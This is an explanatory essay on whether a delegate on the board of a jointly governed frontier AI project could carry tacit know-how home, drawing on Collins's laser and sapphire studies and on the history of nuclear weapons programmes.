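# Can a governance seat in a frontier AI project pass on tacit knowledge?

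## What is tacit knowledge, and how does it pass from one person to another?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, and in some cases cannot. For example, a baker can feel when dough has been kneaded enough, and a mechanic can hear when a bearing is about to fail. Sociologists of science became interested in tacit knowledge in the 1970s because it helps explain why competent research groups often cannot repeat another group's successful experiment from the published paper.

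A similar problem arises in the governance of artificial intelligence. Suppose that several states jointly own or govern a frontier AI project, which aims to build the most capable AI models of its time. A rival state agrees to give up its own frontier development in return for a seat on the project's board. Its partners do not trust it with their documents, so they withhold the code, the engineering reports and above all the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that let whoever holds them run it. But the rival's delegate on the board still visits the sites, listens to technical briefings and asks questions.

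Engineers produce the weights through a training run, a computation that often takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. If some of their know-how is not in any document, then locking up the documents does not protect it, and the delegate might take part of it home. But knowledge that engineers cannot write down may be just as hard to pick up in meetings. Judging the risk requires knowing what kind of knowledge this is and how people in other fields have learned such knowledge from one another.

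### Hidden knowledge and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has set down in words, figures, diagrams or code, so others can copy it without the author's help. Withheld knowledge is explicit knowledge that its owner keeps secret. People often confuse it with tacit knowledge because an outsider lacks both.

Knowledge can be secret without being tacit. Suppose a company keeps its sauce recipe in a safe. The recipe is a list of ingredients, quantities and steps, so a thief who photographs it can learn all of it without meeting the cook. Now suppose the last step is "simmer until thick enough". The cook judges this by the drag of the spoon and has never tried to describe it. This judgment is tacit, and the thief cannot learn it from the recipe. It would remain tacit even if the company published the recipe.

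A secret recipe and a cook's judgement need different protection. A safe can protect the recipe, but once it leaks, the secret is gone for good. The cook's judgement doesn't need a safe, but the kitchen loses it whenever the cook leaves, and an apprentice who works at the stove for long enough may acquire it without anyone having decided to share it.

### Polanyi's claim and Collins's three kinds

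The physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge, started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His example, which *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* discusses, is that people can pick out a familiar face from a million others but usually cannot say how. Polanyi also held that all explicit knowledge depends on tacit knowledge, since somebody has to understand the words and apply them.

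His slogan leaves the meaning of "can" unclear. It might mean that nobody could ever put the knowledge into words, or only that nobody has done so yet. The difference affects what a visitor could learn, because an engineer can answer questions about the second sort. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the British sociologist Harry Collins (2010) dealt with the ambiguity by sorting tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stops people from telling it. He also called these kinds weak, medium and strong.

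Relational tacit knowledge, the weak kind, is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, because of how they relate to each other. They may be keeping it secret, they may not realize the other person needs it, or the subject may never have come up. A technician who knows that one valve sticks in cold weather, but has never been asked about it, has relational tacit knowledge. One conversation is enough to pass it on if the technician is willing and the visitor asks the right question. The visitor might also work it out from seeing a hair dryer taped next to the valve.

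Somatic tacit knowledge is skill in the trained body or senses. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle. According to Polanyi's formula, a rider tipping over by an angle α must steer into a curve on that side with a radius proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. Nobody rides by calculating this. A robot with fast enough reactions might, which led Collins to remark that this part of cycling is less tacit than it looked. People learn by trying to ride and falling off. An instructor speeds up the process, but watching others ride helps very little.

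The third kind, collective tacit knowledge, belongs to a community, and people acquire it through long immersion, by living and working there. Collins gives the example of the rule that one should not walk too close to others in the street. What counts as too close changes with the crowd, the hour and the country, and any further rule written to define it would also need interpreting. Cycling in traffic also depends on collective tacit knowledge, so a single activity can require two kinds of tacit knowledge at once. A foreigner learns the local sense of distance by spending months among the locals, and a lecture is a poor substitute.

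Philosophers have criticized this scheme in several ways. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that the third kind is unnecessary because a social account of how people understand one another can explain the same things. *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (2015) questions both the definition and the name of the relational kind. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, makes a point about secrets that is more useful for the delegate's case. He points out that Collins counts a secret as tacit relative to the people who do not share it, which would make the recipe in the safe tacit for the thief. That usage blurs the distinction between withheld documents and unwritten knowledge, which a policy of withholding documents relies on. It is better to call a secret "withheld" when a document contains it, and to keep "relational" for knowledge that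 exists only in someone's head, whether or not that person is being discreet.

### Who managed to build the laser

In the early 1970s Collins studied how tacit knowledge moves between laboratories, using a device that made success easy to recognise. The TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure") is a carbon dioxide laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first got one working in 1968, when no other laboratory had run a gas laser at more than about half that pressure, and announced it in 1970 after two years of military classification. The device was small and cheap, and most of the parts were standard equipment in any laser laboratory. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

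Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser, by asking each for the names of others. He checked the list against a questionnaire to every British physics department, research grant applications and a literature search, and found no others. He interviewed people at all seven and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come.

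Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. One newcomer group outside the sample built what looked to them like an exact copy of a successful machine, but it did not work, and they gave up when they could not find out why. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in touch with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. In four of the twelve such transfers Collins mapped, somebody had moved for a longer period, on a fellowship, a student placement or a period of work at the source laboratory.

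One thing the written accounts failed to convey was how short a wire had to be. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained that a builder working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance was too high and the laser would not fire. A builder who had visited a working laboratory had seen the capacitor in a metal frame right beside the electrode, and built a similar frame. In the early days, neither the host nor the visitor necessarily knew that the short lead mattered.

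*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this is a strange thing to call knowledge, since nobody involved knew anything about the lead. The objection is fair as philosophy, and it also makes clear that the visitor got the solution by copying an arrangement that included it. Only people who see the whole apparatus up close and then build their own can get a solution this way.

Hosts were often wrong about their own machines. One source laboratory handed out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible. Another cut the shapes roughly with templates and a file, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that not knowing this wasted perhaps six months and £2,000. A pointer, meaning a short statement of what works,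 what failed or what is possible, can save the hearer such a search. A pointer like "Banister rail will do" is explicit once said, and anybody can repeat it, but it is useful only to someone trying to make electrodes.

Every laboratory that passed the skill on had a working laser of its own. Twice, people told Collins that they had tried and failed to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device. The delegate is also a go-between, who hears explanations from engineers on one side and reports to engineers on the other. Two anecdotes are thin evidence, and it is unclear from them whether the go-between had missed the important details or had been unable to answer follow-up questions, but either would be a problem for a diplomat reporting on a training run.

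The study is weaker than its fame suggests on one point, because some of what the articles left out was withheld, not tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that they published enough to prove they had done it but never enough to let anyone else do it. When a much fuller article appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, one American laboratory set out to build a laser from it. It still began by telephoning the authors, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes of graphite instead of aluminium. Collins published before the outcome was known. He also allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help. The British defence laboratory and a French one had been at most six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version. He thought the case was probably unusually favourable to his thesis, because the field was so new that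 scientists had not learned its tricks during their training.

Collins has since put the finding more strongly than his 1974 paper supports. He said in the 2021 interview that nobody could make the laser work without having spent time in a laboratory that had one, but in the paper telephone calls counted too.

### Twenty years of trying to measure sapphire

His second study is about measuring the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire. Q describes how slowly a material's vibrations die away; a bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, and from about 1980 a group at Moscow State University under Vladimir Braginsky had been reporting values of up to 4×10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this. Until the summer of 1999 none of them got above about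 5×10⁷, and some Western physicists had begun to doubt the Russian figures.

The method was well understood. The experimenter hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread, pumps the air out of the chamber, sets the crystal ringing with an electric field and watches the vibration fade. The skill lies in keeping energy from leaking into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, because any leak makes the Q look lower than it is.

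*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how the Glasgow group set out to learn from the Russians in person. In the summer of 1998, some of the group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a member of the Moscow team, whom Collins calls Checkhov, worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group spent three weeks testing a crystal Checkhov had left behind, using twenty different suspensions, but measured a Q no higher than 2×10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had told them. He returned with another crystal in the summer of 1999. He and the group worked ninety hours in eight days, and in mid-June they measured a Q of over 10⁸, the first in the West. A member of the Glasgow team who had been there for Checkhov's visits later repeated the measurement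 at Stanford, using an American crystal and with no Russians present.

The visits first changed what the Glasgow physicists believed. After a few days in Moscow they were sure that the Russian results were genuine, although they had not seen a high reading there. That confidence survived months of failure and the problem with the wrong crystal, and it kept them working. A physicist who had built a different laser described the same effect to Collins: "Once you know it will go you can do it."

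The Glasgow group also learned how to work, and their leader said the main lesson was patience. They had tended to accept a value after a morning of consistent runs, while Checkhov would go on for days, making tiny changes. He saved time by pumping down for about half as long, because he could find out most of what he needed in a poorer vacuum. He also used very short threads, which made the pendulum less likely to draw energy from the crystal. He hung the crystal on fine Chinese silk, where Glasgow had used steel piano wire, and greased the silk with lard or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and found that only some of them had suitable skin.

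Much of this was in print. A book by Braginsky's group, available in English since 1985, mentions that pork fat is important where the thread touches the crystal, and it includes a drawing of a crystal on a very short suspension. A reader could easily take the drawing as a mere sketch. Western groups had the text and the drawing, but they didn't grasp how much each detail mattered until they watched how much trouble Checkhov took over it.

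Collins used the sapphire case to list five kinds of knowledge that personal contact can pass on. His list came nine years before the threefold scheme, under which most of the sapphire know-how would count as relational. He sorted the details loosely, and several fit more than one of the five kinds.

| Kind | What it is | In the sapphire work |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Tricks of the trade that experimenters keep to themselves, or that journals have no room for | The poorer vacuum that is good enough for trial runs |
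| Mismatched salience | The two sides attend to different variables, so one does not think to tell and the other does not know what to ask | The very short thread |
| Ostensive | Words and pictures fail, but pointing, showing or feeling works | How much grease is enough; how much care the clamp needs |
| Unrecognised | The expert does something important without realising it, and the visitor copies the habit | Parts of the handling of threads and clamps, until the two groups worked out why they mattered |
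| Uncognised or uncognisable | Abilities such as fluent speech, which people learn by unconscious imitation | Nothing of note, because both groups already shared the language of physics |

The last row matters for interpreting the result because the Glasgow group were already physicists. They had the vacuum chamber, the interferometer and years of failed attempts behind them, and it still took three separate weeks of working side by side before the first success. As with the laser, contact was not the only way to succeed. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had confirmed the Russian values on its own, using tungsten wire.

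### Forms of contact, and what transfer depends on

The visits in these studies had little in common with a board member's tour. It helps to distinguish four forms of contact. On a site visit, outsiders spend a few hours or days at a laboratory or data centre, looking around and asking staff questions. In a briefing, project staff explain a technical matter that they have chosen and prepared. Board deliberation is the discussion before a decision, in which members hear, for example, why a training run is late or why staff want to drop one approach and fund another. In a secondment, a partner's employee works inside the project for months or years. Governance participation means overseeing a project without doing its technical work, so it includes the first three forms but not secondment. Checkhov's stay in Glasgow lasted only weeks, but it was closer to a secondment than to a site visit because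 specialists worked together on the same machine.

How much passes in any of these depends first on what the host shows, and a host can hold back a good deal while appearing hospitable. In Collins's laser study, no one reported an outright refusal of a visit, and nearly every laboratory claimed to be open to everyone. But some showed only part of the set-up, and others answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed details they didn't know to ask about. One scientist told Collins that he gave visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The most generous laboratory was the British defence establishment, which was so far ahead of the universities that it had little to fear from them. Nearly all the laboratories preferred to deal with people who had something to offer in return, and a state that has closed down its own frontier programme would soon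 have little to offer.

The length of contact matters too, but the studies suggest that repeated contact matters more than total hours. Laser builders typically visited, went home, failed, and then telephoned or visited again, having learned from the failure what to ask next. The Glasgow group went through the same cycle between 1998 and 1999. A delegate might well attend more meetings than any of these physicists made visits, but if nobody at home is attempting a training run, there are no failures between meetings to help the delegate ask better questions.

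The third condition is what the recipient already knows. Collins found that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on its initial expertise. A spokesman for the Canadian laboratory, looking at another group's laser, noticed that its success depended on the inductance of the transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. He said that only his previous experience had enabled him to see this.

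Economists and management scholars call this condition absorptive capacity: a recipient's ability to recognise, understand and use outside knowledge. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term in its present sense in a 1990 paper about firms. They argued that the ability depends largely on related knowledge the firm already has, and that a company's own research therefore both produces inventions and keeps the company able to use other people's. So a firm that stops doing research in a fast-moving field may lose the ability to judge what its rivals are doing, and may not notice the loss.

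Cohen and Levinthal wrote about companies, but the delegate's government faces much the same problem. When it joins the project, it may still employ hundreds of engineers who have carried out large training runs, and a chance remark about a failed run could save them months of work. If the government keeps its side of the agreement, those engineers move to other work, and the project replaces the chips and methods they know. The government can slow this loss by keeping a research group working on smaller models or by sending an engineer to the board instead of a diplomat.

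## Did missing tacit knowledge slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

Collins studied small groups of physicists trying to reproduce small devices, and most of their hosts were at least partly willing to help. The spread of nuclear weapons is a much larger case, in which governments did their best to stop the knowledge from moving. Some nuclear programmes had another country's documents but no contact with its engineers, which is nearly the reverse of the delegate's position. If documents alone let a country build a bomb quickly, the know-how in people's heads can't have added much, but if documents were of little use without people, the delegate's conversations deserve more attention.

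### The argument that the bomb could be uninvented

The classic study of this question comes from two researchers at the University of Edinburgh. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, asked whether humanity could ever lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. The usual view was that it could not, because nobody can undo a discovery. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reprinted the article with light editing. The argument has three premises:

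1. Explicit knowledge lasts as long as copies of it do, but tacit knowledge lasts only while people practise it and train successors.
2. Designing and making nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge that people gain by doing that work.
3. People who have to re-create lost tacit knowledge cannot count on finding it any easier than the people who first acquired it.

If all design and production of nuclear weapons stopped for about two generations, the diagrams and reports would survive, but nobody would have the skill to build from them. Engineers would have to reinvent much of the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi called this uninvention.

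A state that has never built a bomb, and has the plans but cannot talk to anyone who has used them, is in much the same position as those future engineers. This leads to two predictions: the state should find the work nearly as hard as the pioneers did, and its copy should differ from the original. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, for which MacKenzie and Spinardi offered evidence from the first bomb project, interviews with designers and the history of later programmes.

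### How Los Alamos outgrew its plans

In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave five lectures to new arrivals at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. By then the basic idea of the bomb was essentially complete. Some leading physicists thought the only hard part left was producing the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller that once there was enough plutonium, putting a bomb together would be easy.

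The early staffing plans were also optimistic. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, wrote in May 1942 that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. That autumn John Manley planned a laboratory for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000.

According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the physicists had mainly misjudged the practical work. They expected to buy a gun from the army or navy for the simpler of the two bomb designs, but no existing gun would do, so Los Alamos had to design most of it. The staff also had to learn to refine and shape metals that few people had handled. In at least one case, they clearly needed one person's experience. The theorists were approaching an unfamiliar branch of physics too formally until Geoffrey Taylor, an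 expert on fluid motion who came with the British mission, gave them most of their intuitive grasp of it.

But the growth in staff shows only that the work was hard, not that the missing knowledge was tacit. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of elsewhere. The worst shock came in the spring of 1944, when physicists measured plutonium from reactors and found that it behaved differently from the tiny samples studied before. This ruled out the design they had planned for it. The finding could be written down in a sentence, but nobody could have made it earlier because there had been no reactor plutonium to measure. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that the physicists might only have lacked explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering. They thought the history suggested otherwise, but only tentatively, because historians had not been looking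 for the difference between tacit and explicit knowledge.

### What weapon designers said about their work

Between 1989 and 1991, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, most of them at Los Alamos and Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. By then, designers used computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, based mostly on well-established physics. One could reasonably have expected these programs to replace personal skill.

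The interviewees said that computer programs hadn't replaced designers' judgement. The programs were approximations, and designers considered a prediction pretty good if the measured yield came within 25 per cent of it. Designers used their judgement to decide which simplifications were safe, which results to trust and which small defects mattered. One designer had tried to put all this into a classified textbook and found he couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic".

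New weapons designers learned by working beside senior ones, who also reviewed their proposals. Even a recruit with a background in the relevant physics needed five years to become useful, and full training might take ten. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another put the late-1980s figure at about seventy.

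Factories depended on the designers' judgement too. Weapon parts inevitably picked up nicks and scratches, and it would have cost too much to discard or fully test every damaged part. So the factories sent reports on the damage to the laboratories, where designers decided whether it mattered. Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system.

The interviewees also recalled the voluntary moratorium on testing that the United States began in 1958, which lasted three years. People came to trust the computer programs more during it, especially the younger staff once older colleagues had left. Afterwards, an underground test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. This fits the idea that judgement decays without practice, though a flaw in the model could explain the error just as well.

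All this testimony came from people with a stake in the matter. Many designers opposed a comprehensive ban on nuclear testing, and their case was stronger if good judgement could come only from testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi raised this concern themselves, adding that an elite whose jobs were under threat might be justifying its own existence. But they noted that the role of tacit knowledge was not denied by the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban, or by the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. *Nuclear Weapons Experts* (Spinardi, 1998) later argued more generally that disagreements over what such knowledge contains and how much it matters line up with social interests.

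Even if the designers were honest, the interviews are also limited because nearly all of them had worked on very refined weapons. The armed forces wanted more explosive power for less weight, so the laboratories had moved towards designs in which a small change could cause failure. Designers called this working "near the cliff". Small changes are much less likely to make heavier, simpler weapons fail, and a state can choose such a design for its first bomb. The ten-year apprenticeship is therefore weak evidence of what that state needs to know.

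### The programmes that came after

The history of later programmes is better evidence on that point. The dates below are from MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology.

| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | Years between | First hydrogen bomb test | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | Yes, from documents |
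| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 | Yes, with staff who had been at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 | No evidence of it |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | 1967 | No evidence of it |

No later country built a bomb as fast as the United States did, although all of them knew from the start that it was possible. The most striking case is the Soviet Union, which had good documents but nobody to explain them. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier his description of the plutonium bomb, with a detailed diagram. Later that year, the papers reached Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and a few trusted colleagues. They were already working on their own design, but decided it would be safer to copy the American one.

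Copying the American bomb still took the Soviets four years, even though Stalin gave the work enormous priority. When Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the first design centre, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later wrote that Fuchs's information had not greatly reduced the experimental work, because his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Engineering seems to have caused the most trouble. The physicists knew little about mass production, and the centre had to bring in senior engineers to run the mechanical and electrical work. The finished bomb was very close to the American one but not identical, as the second prediction would suggest.

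In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis concludes that the Soviet team had to reinvent the Americans' tacit knowledge. That is probably part of the explanation, but repeating an experiment doesn't prove that the documents were inadequate. A team working from stolen plans can't ask the author about anything unclear, and it has good reason to check the figures before risking its plutonium on them. The documents did save some work. Together with what the Americans had published, they gave the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once. The Soviet Union was also building an entire atomic industry during the same four years.

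Britain's case is evidence against using delay to measure missing tacit knowledge. Its team included people who had worked at Los Alamos, yet it took a year longer than the Soviet team, which had only documents. Britain had less money for producing fissile material, and other parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff. These obstacles probably explain more of the delay than differences in what the two teams knew.

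Pakistan may be another case of a country that had the plans for a bomb but lacked people who knew how to build it. According to American officials, China gave it the detailed design of a bomb that China had already tested, but Pakistan still needed several years to master an important part of it. One official reportedly said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis, relying on news reports, writes that China also supplied enough uranium for two bombs, and judges that the gift barely sped Pakistan up. But the programme was secret and nobody knows how long it would have taken without Chinese help, so this is weaker evidence than the Soviet case.

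### Livermore and its first failures

The United States opened Livermore in September 1952, and the laboratory's early history is closer to a controlled experiment than that of any weapons programme abroad. Staff with the right clearances could consult the diagrams and data from Los Alamos, and the laboratory could draw on the existing national stock of fissile material. But only a small minority of the staff seem to have designed a nuclear weapon before, and the two laboratories got on badly. Livermore's founder, Edward Teller, had criticised Los Alamos, and people there felt that they had not received proper credit for the first hydrogen explosion. Los Alamos gave Livermore some technical help, but working together in person was often difficult.

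Livermore's first two tests, on 31 March and 11 April 1953, failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. In April 1954 the laboratory's first hydrogen bomb produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore did not have a successful test until March 1955.

Dennis takes these failures as evidence that even well-trained people with full access to classified information find it hard to make a weapon. But they don't show that Livermore was unable to build a Los Alamos bomb from the records, because it deliberately chose not to copy Los Alamos. Both devices that failed in 1953 used an unusual form of uranium, which the designers hoped would lead to smaller weapons. More experienced designers might have warned against this idea, so a lack of judgement may have caused the two failures.

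Countries with much less access to American records did better on their first attempt. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell in 1995, every first test abroad had succeeded. An informed source told them that rumours of a failed Indian test before the successful one in 1974 were false. They accepted that this record counts against a strong version of their thesis. If builders had unknowingly lacked some essential skill, at least a few first bombs should have failed.

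The cost of fissile material may explain the pattern. Foreign programmes had spent years and huge sums producing their first few kilograms, so it made sense to test everything else thoroughly before using them. Any lack of skill would then add years of work instead of causing a failed explosion. Livermore could draw on an existing stock of fissile material, so a failure mattered less.

### Why the dates cannot measure the delay

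Weapon design was a small part of these programmes. At the peak of construction, 45,000 people were building the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. In 1945 the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used more electricity than Canada had produced during the Second World War. Each of the later countries in the table also had to produce its own fissile material, which could have set the date of its first test however good its designers were. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that they could not tell how long the design work would have taken if the material had been available from the start. Differences in funding and urgency made comparisons even harder. For these reasons, they declined to estimate the delay.

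Three of the four later countries moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the seven years the United States had needed, and only France took longer. The interviewees also had more confidence in explicit knowledge for this step than for the atomic bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that tacit knowledge might matter mostly for a country's first bomb. By the time the four countries started on the hydrogen bomb, their designers had already tested an atomic bomb successfully, so they may have had much of the skill they needed.

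### A design from the library

In 1964 Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a few capable physicists could design a usable nuclear weapon from published sources alone. It tested design separately from everything else needed to make a weapon. The name referred to a worry at the time that an unknown number of countries would follow the first four nuclear powers.

*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes how the experiment was run. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work part-time, and Robert Selden joined in 1965. All three had received their doctorates in 1964, and none had training in the specialised physics of weapon design. They could read anything unclassified and ask Livermore staff to carry out calculations or experiments that used only open information. A committee led by James Frank, an experienced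 weapon designer, supervised them.

The committee kept the three apart from the rest of the laboratory and required all questions and answers to be in writing, to prevent accidental hints through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". Support staff were also not to volunteer anything. Frank compared them to the New Englander in an old joke who assures a tourist that this is the road to Boston but doesn't mention that he is driving the wrong way. Experienced weapon designers therefore believed that even a glance could show a newcomer which ideas to drop.

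The physicists handed in their final design in December 1966. It had taken about three person-years, nearly half of which went into writing reports. They did not learn whether the design would work until after their last briefing at Livermore. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, Frank told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about as big as the Hiroshima explosion.

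Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, recalls the attention that the summary report drew in 2003 as an official study saying that there were essentially no secrets left in the design of nuclear weapons. The result also challenges premise 2. If beginners could produce a workable basic design in three person-years, a basic design does not require the long apprenticeship that the interviewees described.

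The experiment, however, stopped short of the stage at which most national programmes struggled. Dobson and colleagues explained that Livermore had excluded the production of fissile material, engineering and fabrication. Nobody built the device, so the verdict rested on the laboratory's own expertise. The participants were also unusually able. The laboratory ranked them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and Frank, when asked whether any three physicists could have done it, suggested not. Unlike the pioneers at Los Alamos, they also knew that a bomb would work and could read twenty years of newer literature on the underlying physics.

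Frank did not think that blueprints were enough either. When he introduced the briefing, he said that stolen plans might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was at least as important and most technical people would consider it much harder to transfer. His view is consistent with the Soviet experience. Together, the two cases suggest that the knowledge that was hard to get from paper was mostly about how to make things, such as sound castings and reliable circuits, and that the basic design depended on it much less.

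### What states could buy, hire or learn from the news

Tacit skills do not always stay tacit. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, and a newcomer now only has to learn to operate it. If nuclear work had changed in the same way, the early programmes would be a poor guide to later ones.

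MacKenzie and Spinardi tested this possibility against Iraq, whose programme international inspectors examined in detail after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had plenty of money, a fairly large technical workforce and ample computing power. It had searched the open literature thoroughly and bought specialised equipment and software from companies in several Western countries. Yet after some fifteen years it had no bomb. Its staff had produced at least five designs, each better than the last, but had finished none of them, which observers blamed on a lack of skilled people.

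Iraq also faced other obstacles. In 1981 Israel bombed the reactor that Iraq may have planned to use as its source of plutonium, which left it with the harder task of enriching uranium. Dennis points out that Iraq chose an enrichment method from the Manhattan Project that was too slow to supply more than a few bombs. Western governments intercepted some of its purchases, and then the war ended the programme. Iraq's failure shows that buying equipment does not guarantee success, but with so many obstacles we can't tell how much the missing skill mattered.

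States can also try to recruit people who already have the relevant experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that engineers can bring useful experience from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons, so a country doesn't need a former bomb designer for every task. Dennis writes that Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach one specialised skill. He is more doubtful about Libya. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan reportedly promised Libya a complete production system, but it's unclear who there could have used it, and Libya would have depended on its supplier for the skill to assemble a weapon.

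A very crude bomb might demand less skill than any of these programmes needed. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that a small group with fissile material could make one using ordinary equipment. Teller dismissed the idea, and Taylor later co-authored a more cautious analysis, concluding that the group would need specialists from several fields and people with hands-on experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi knew of no one who had tried it, but did not think they could rule it out.

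Some of the most useful information took no skill or personal contact to acquire. Before 1945 most governments doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify the cost. The American explosions removed that doubt, and the Soviet Union quickly turned a modest research effort into a national priority. Britain's test in 1952 weakened the belief in France that only a superpower could build a bomb, and China's in 1964 encouraged poorer countries. The United States also disclosed that it had produced both plutonium and enriched uranium, so the Soviet Union could safely concentrate on plutonium first. These are all pointers, which governments learned from explosions and official publications. They reduced the risk of spending years on something impossible, but a country still had to learn how to do the work.

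### A delay of unknown length

Dennis concludes that missing tacit knowledge is a "show slower" and not a show stopper. He expects a programme without it to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. But he thinks a state with enough money, time and civilian nuclear experience will be hard to stop if it makes the bomb a priority, and he gives North Korea as an example.

The claim that missing tacit knowledge does not stop a nuclear weapons programme has strong support. The Soviet Union, France and China all succeeded without extensive personal contact with earlier designers. However, MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology covers only programmes that they believed had succeeded, so it leaves out any government that gave up because its engineers could not solve the practical problems. The record therefore shows that determined states could manage without this knowledge, but not how many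 others its absence discouraged.

The claim that missing tacit knowledge slows a programme down has less support. Some delay is likely, because the Soviet programme had good documents and still had so much work to do. But the length of that delay is unknown, since the national programmes were building factories and reactors while they learned. Livermore is the exception, because it had the documents and the fissile material from the start. It took two and a half years to achieve a successful test, though some of that time went to designs that Los Alamos had never tested.

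## What did states learn from partial access to another state's nuclear programme?

Several states in the early nuclear age were closer to the delegate's position than were the Soviet engineers who copied the American bomb from papers alone. Britain sent scientists to work in the American bomb laboratory, but they had to leave the records there. China paid for a share of a physics institute near Moscow and later heard lectures from Soviet bomb designers. Americans told France whether its own projects were on the right track. None of these states had only a board seat, but together they cover most kinds of contact a delegate might have, from daily laboratory work to yes-or-no answers.

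### Britain's scientists at Los Alamos

Britain had the deepest access. According to MacKenzie, more than twenty British scientists worked at Los Alamos, spread widely across its divisions. Some did central work, including Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist who had co-written a 1940 memorandum arguing that a bomb was feasible. In practice they were secondees, working on the laboratory's problems alongside American colleagues.

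An American law ended the collaboration with Britain in 1946, and under the two countries' agreement the British left the written records behind. When Britain began its own bomb project the following year, former members of the British mission to Los Alamos helped compile "a working manual" from memory. The aim was to copy the American plutonium bomb without repeating most of the work. Klaus Fuchs was especially helpful because his spying for the Soviet Union had given him an outstanding memory of what Los Alamos had done. Unlike his colleagues, he had also taken papers out of the laboratory, so the manual does not reflect only what honest secondees could remember.

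The former mission members could clearly list the bomb's components and explain the principle behind it. This was explicit knowledge, and keeping the papers in New Mexico had not protected it. Figures were harder to bring back, and the British had to repeat some experiments because the detailed results had stayed at Los Alamos.

The British also had gaps in their knowledge where none of them had worked. Twenty people could not cover a laboratory with a technical staff of thousands, and they had learned more about what the finished parts should be like than about how to make them. They knew a few useful techniques for working with plutonium, but their knowledge of its metallurgy was "sketchy", and none of them knew how to make a crucible that the molten metal would not corrode. They had similar trouble with the chemistry of polonium, another rare material in the bomb.

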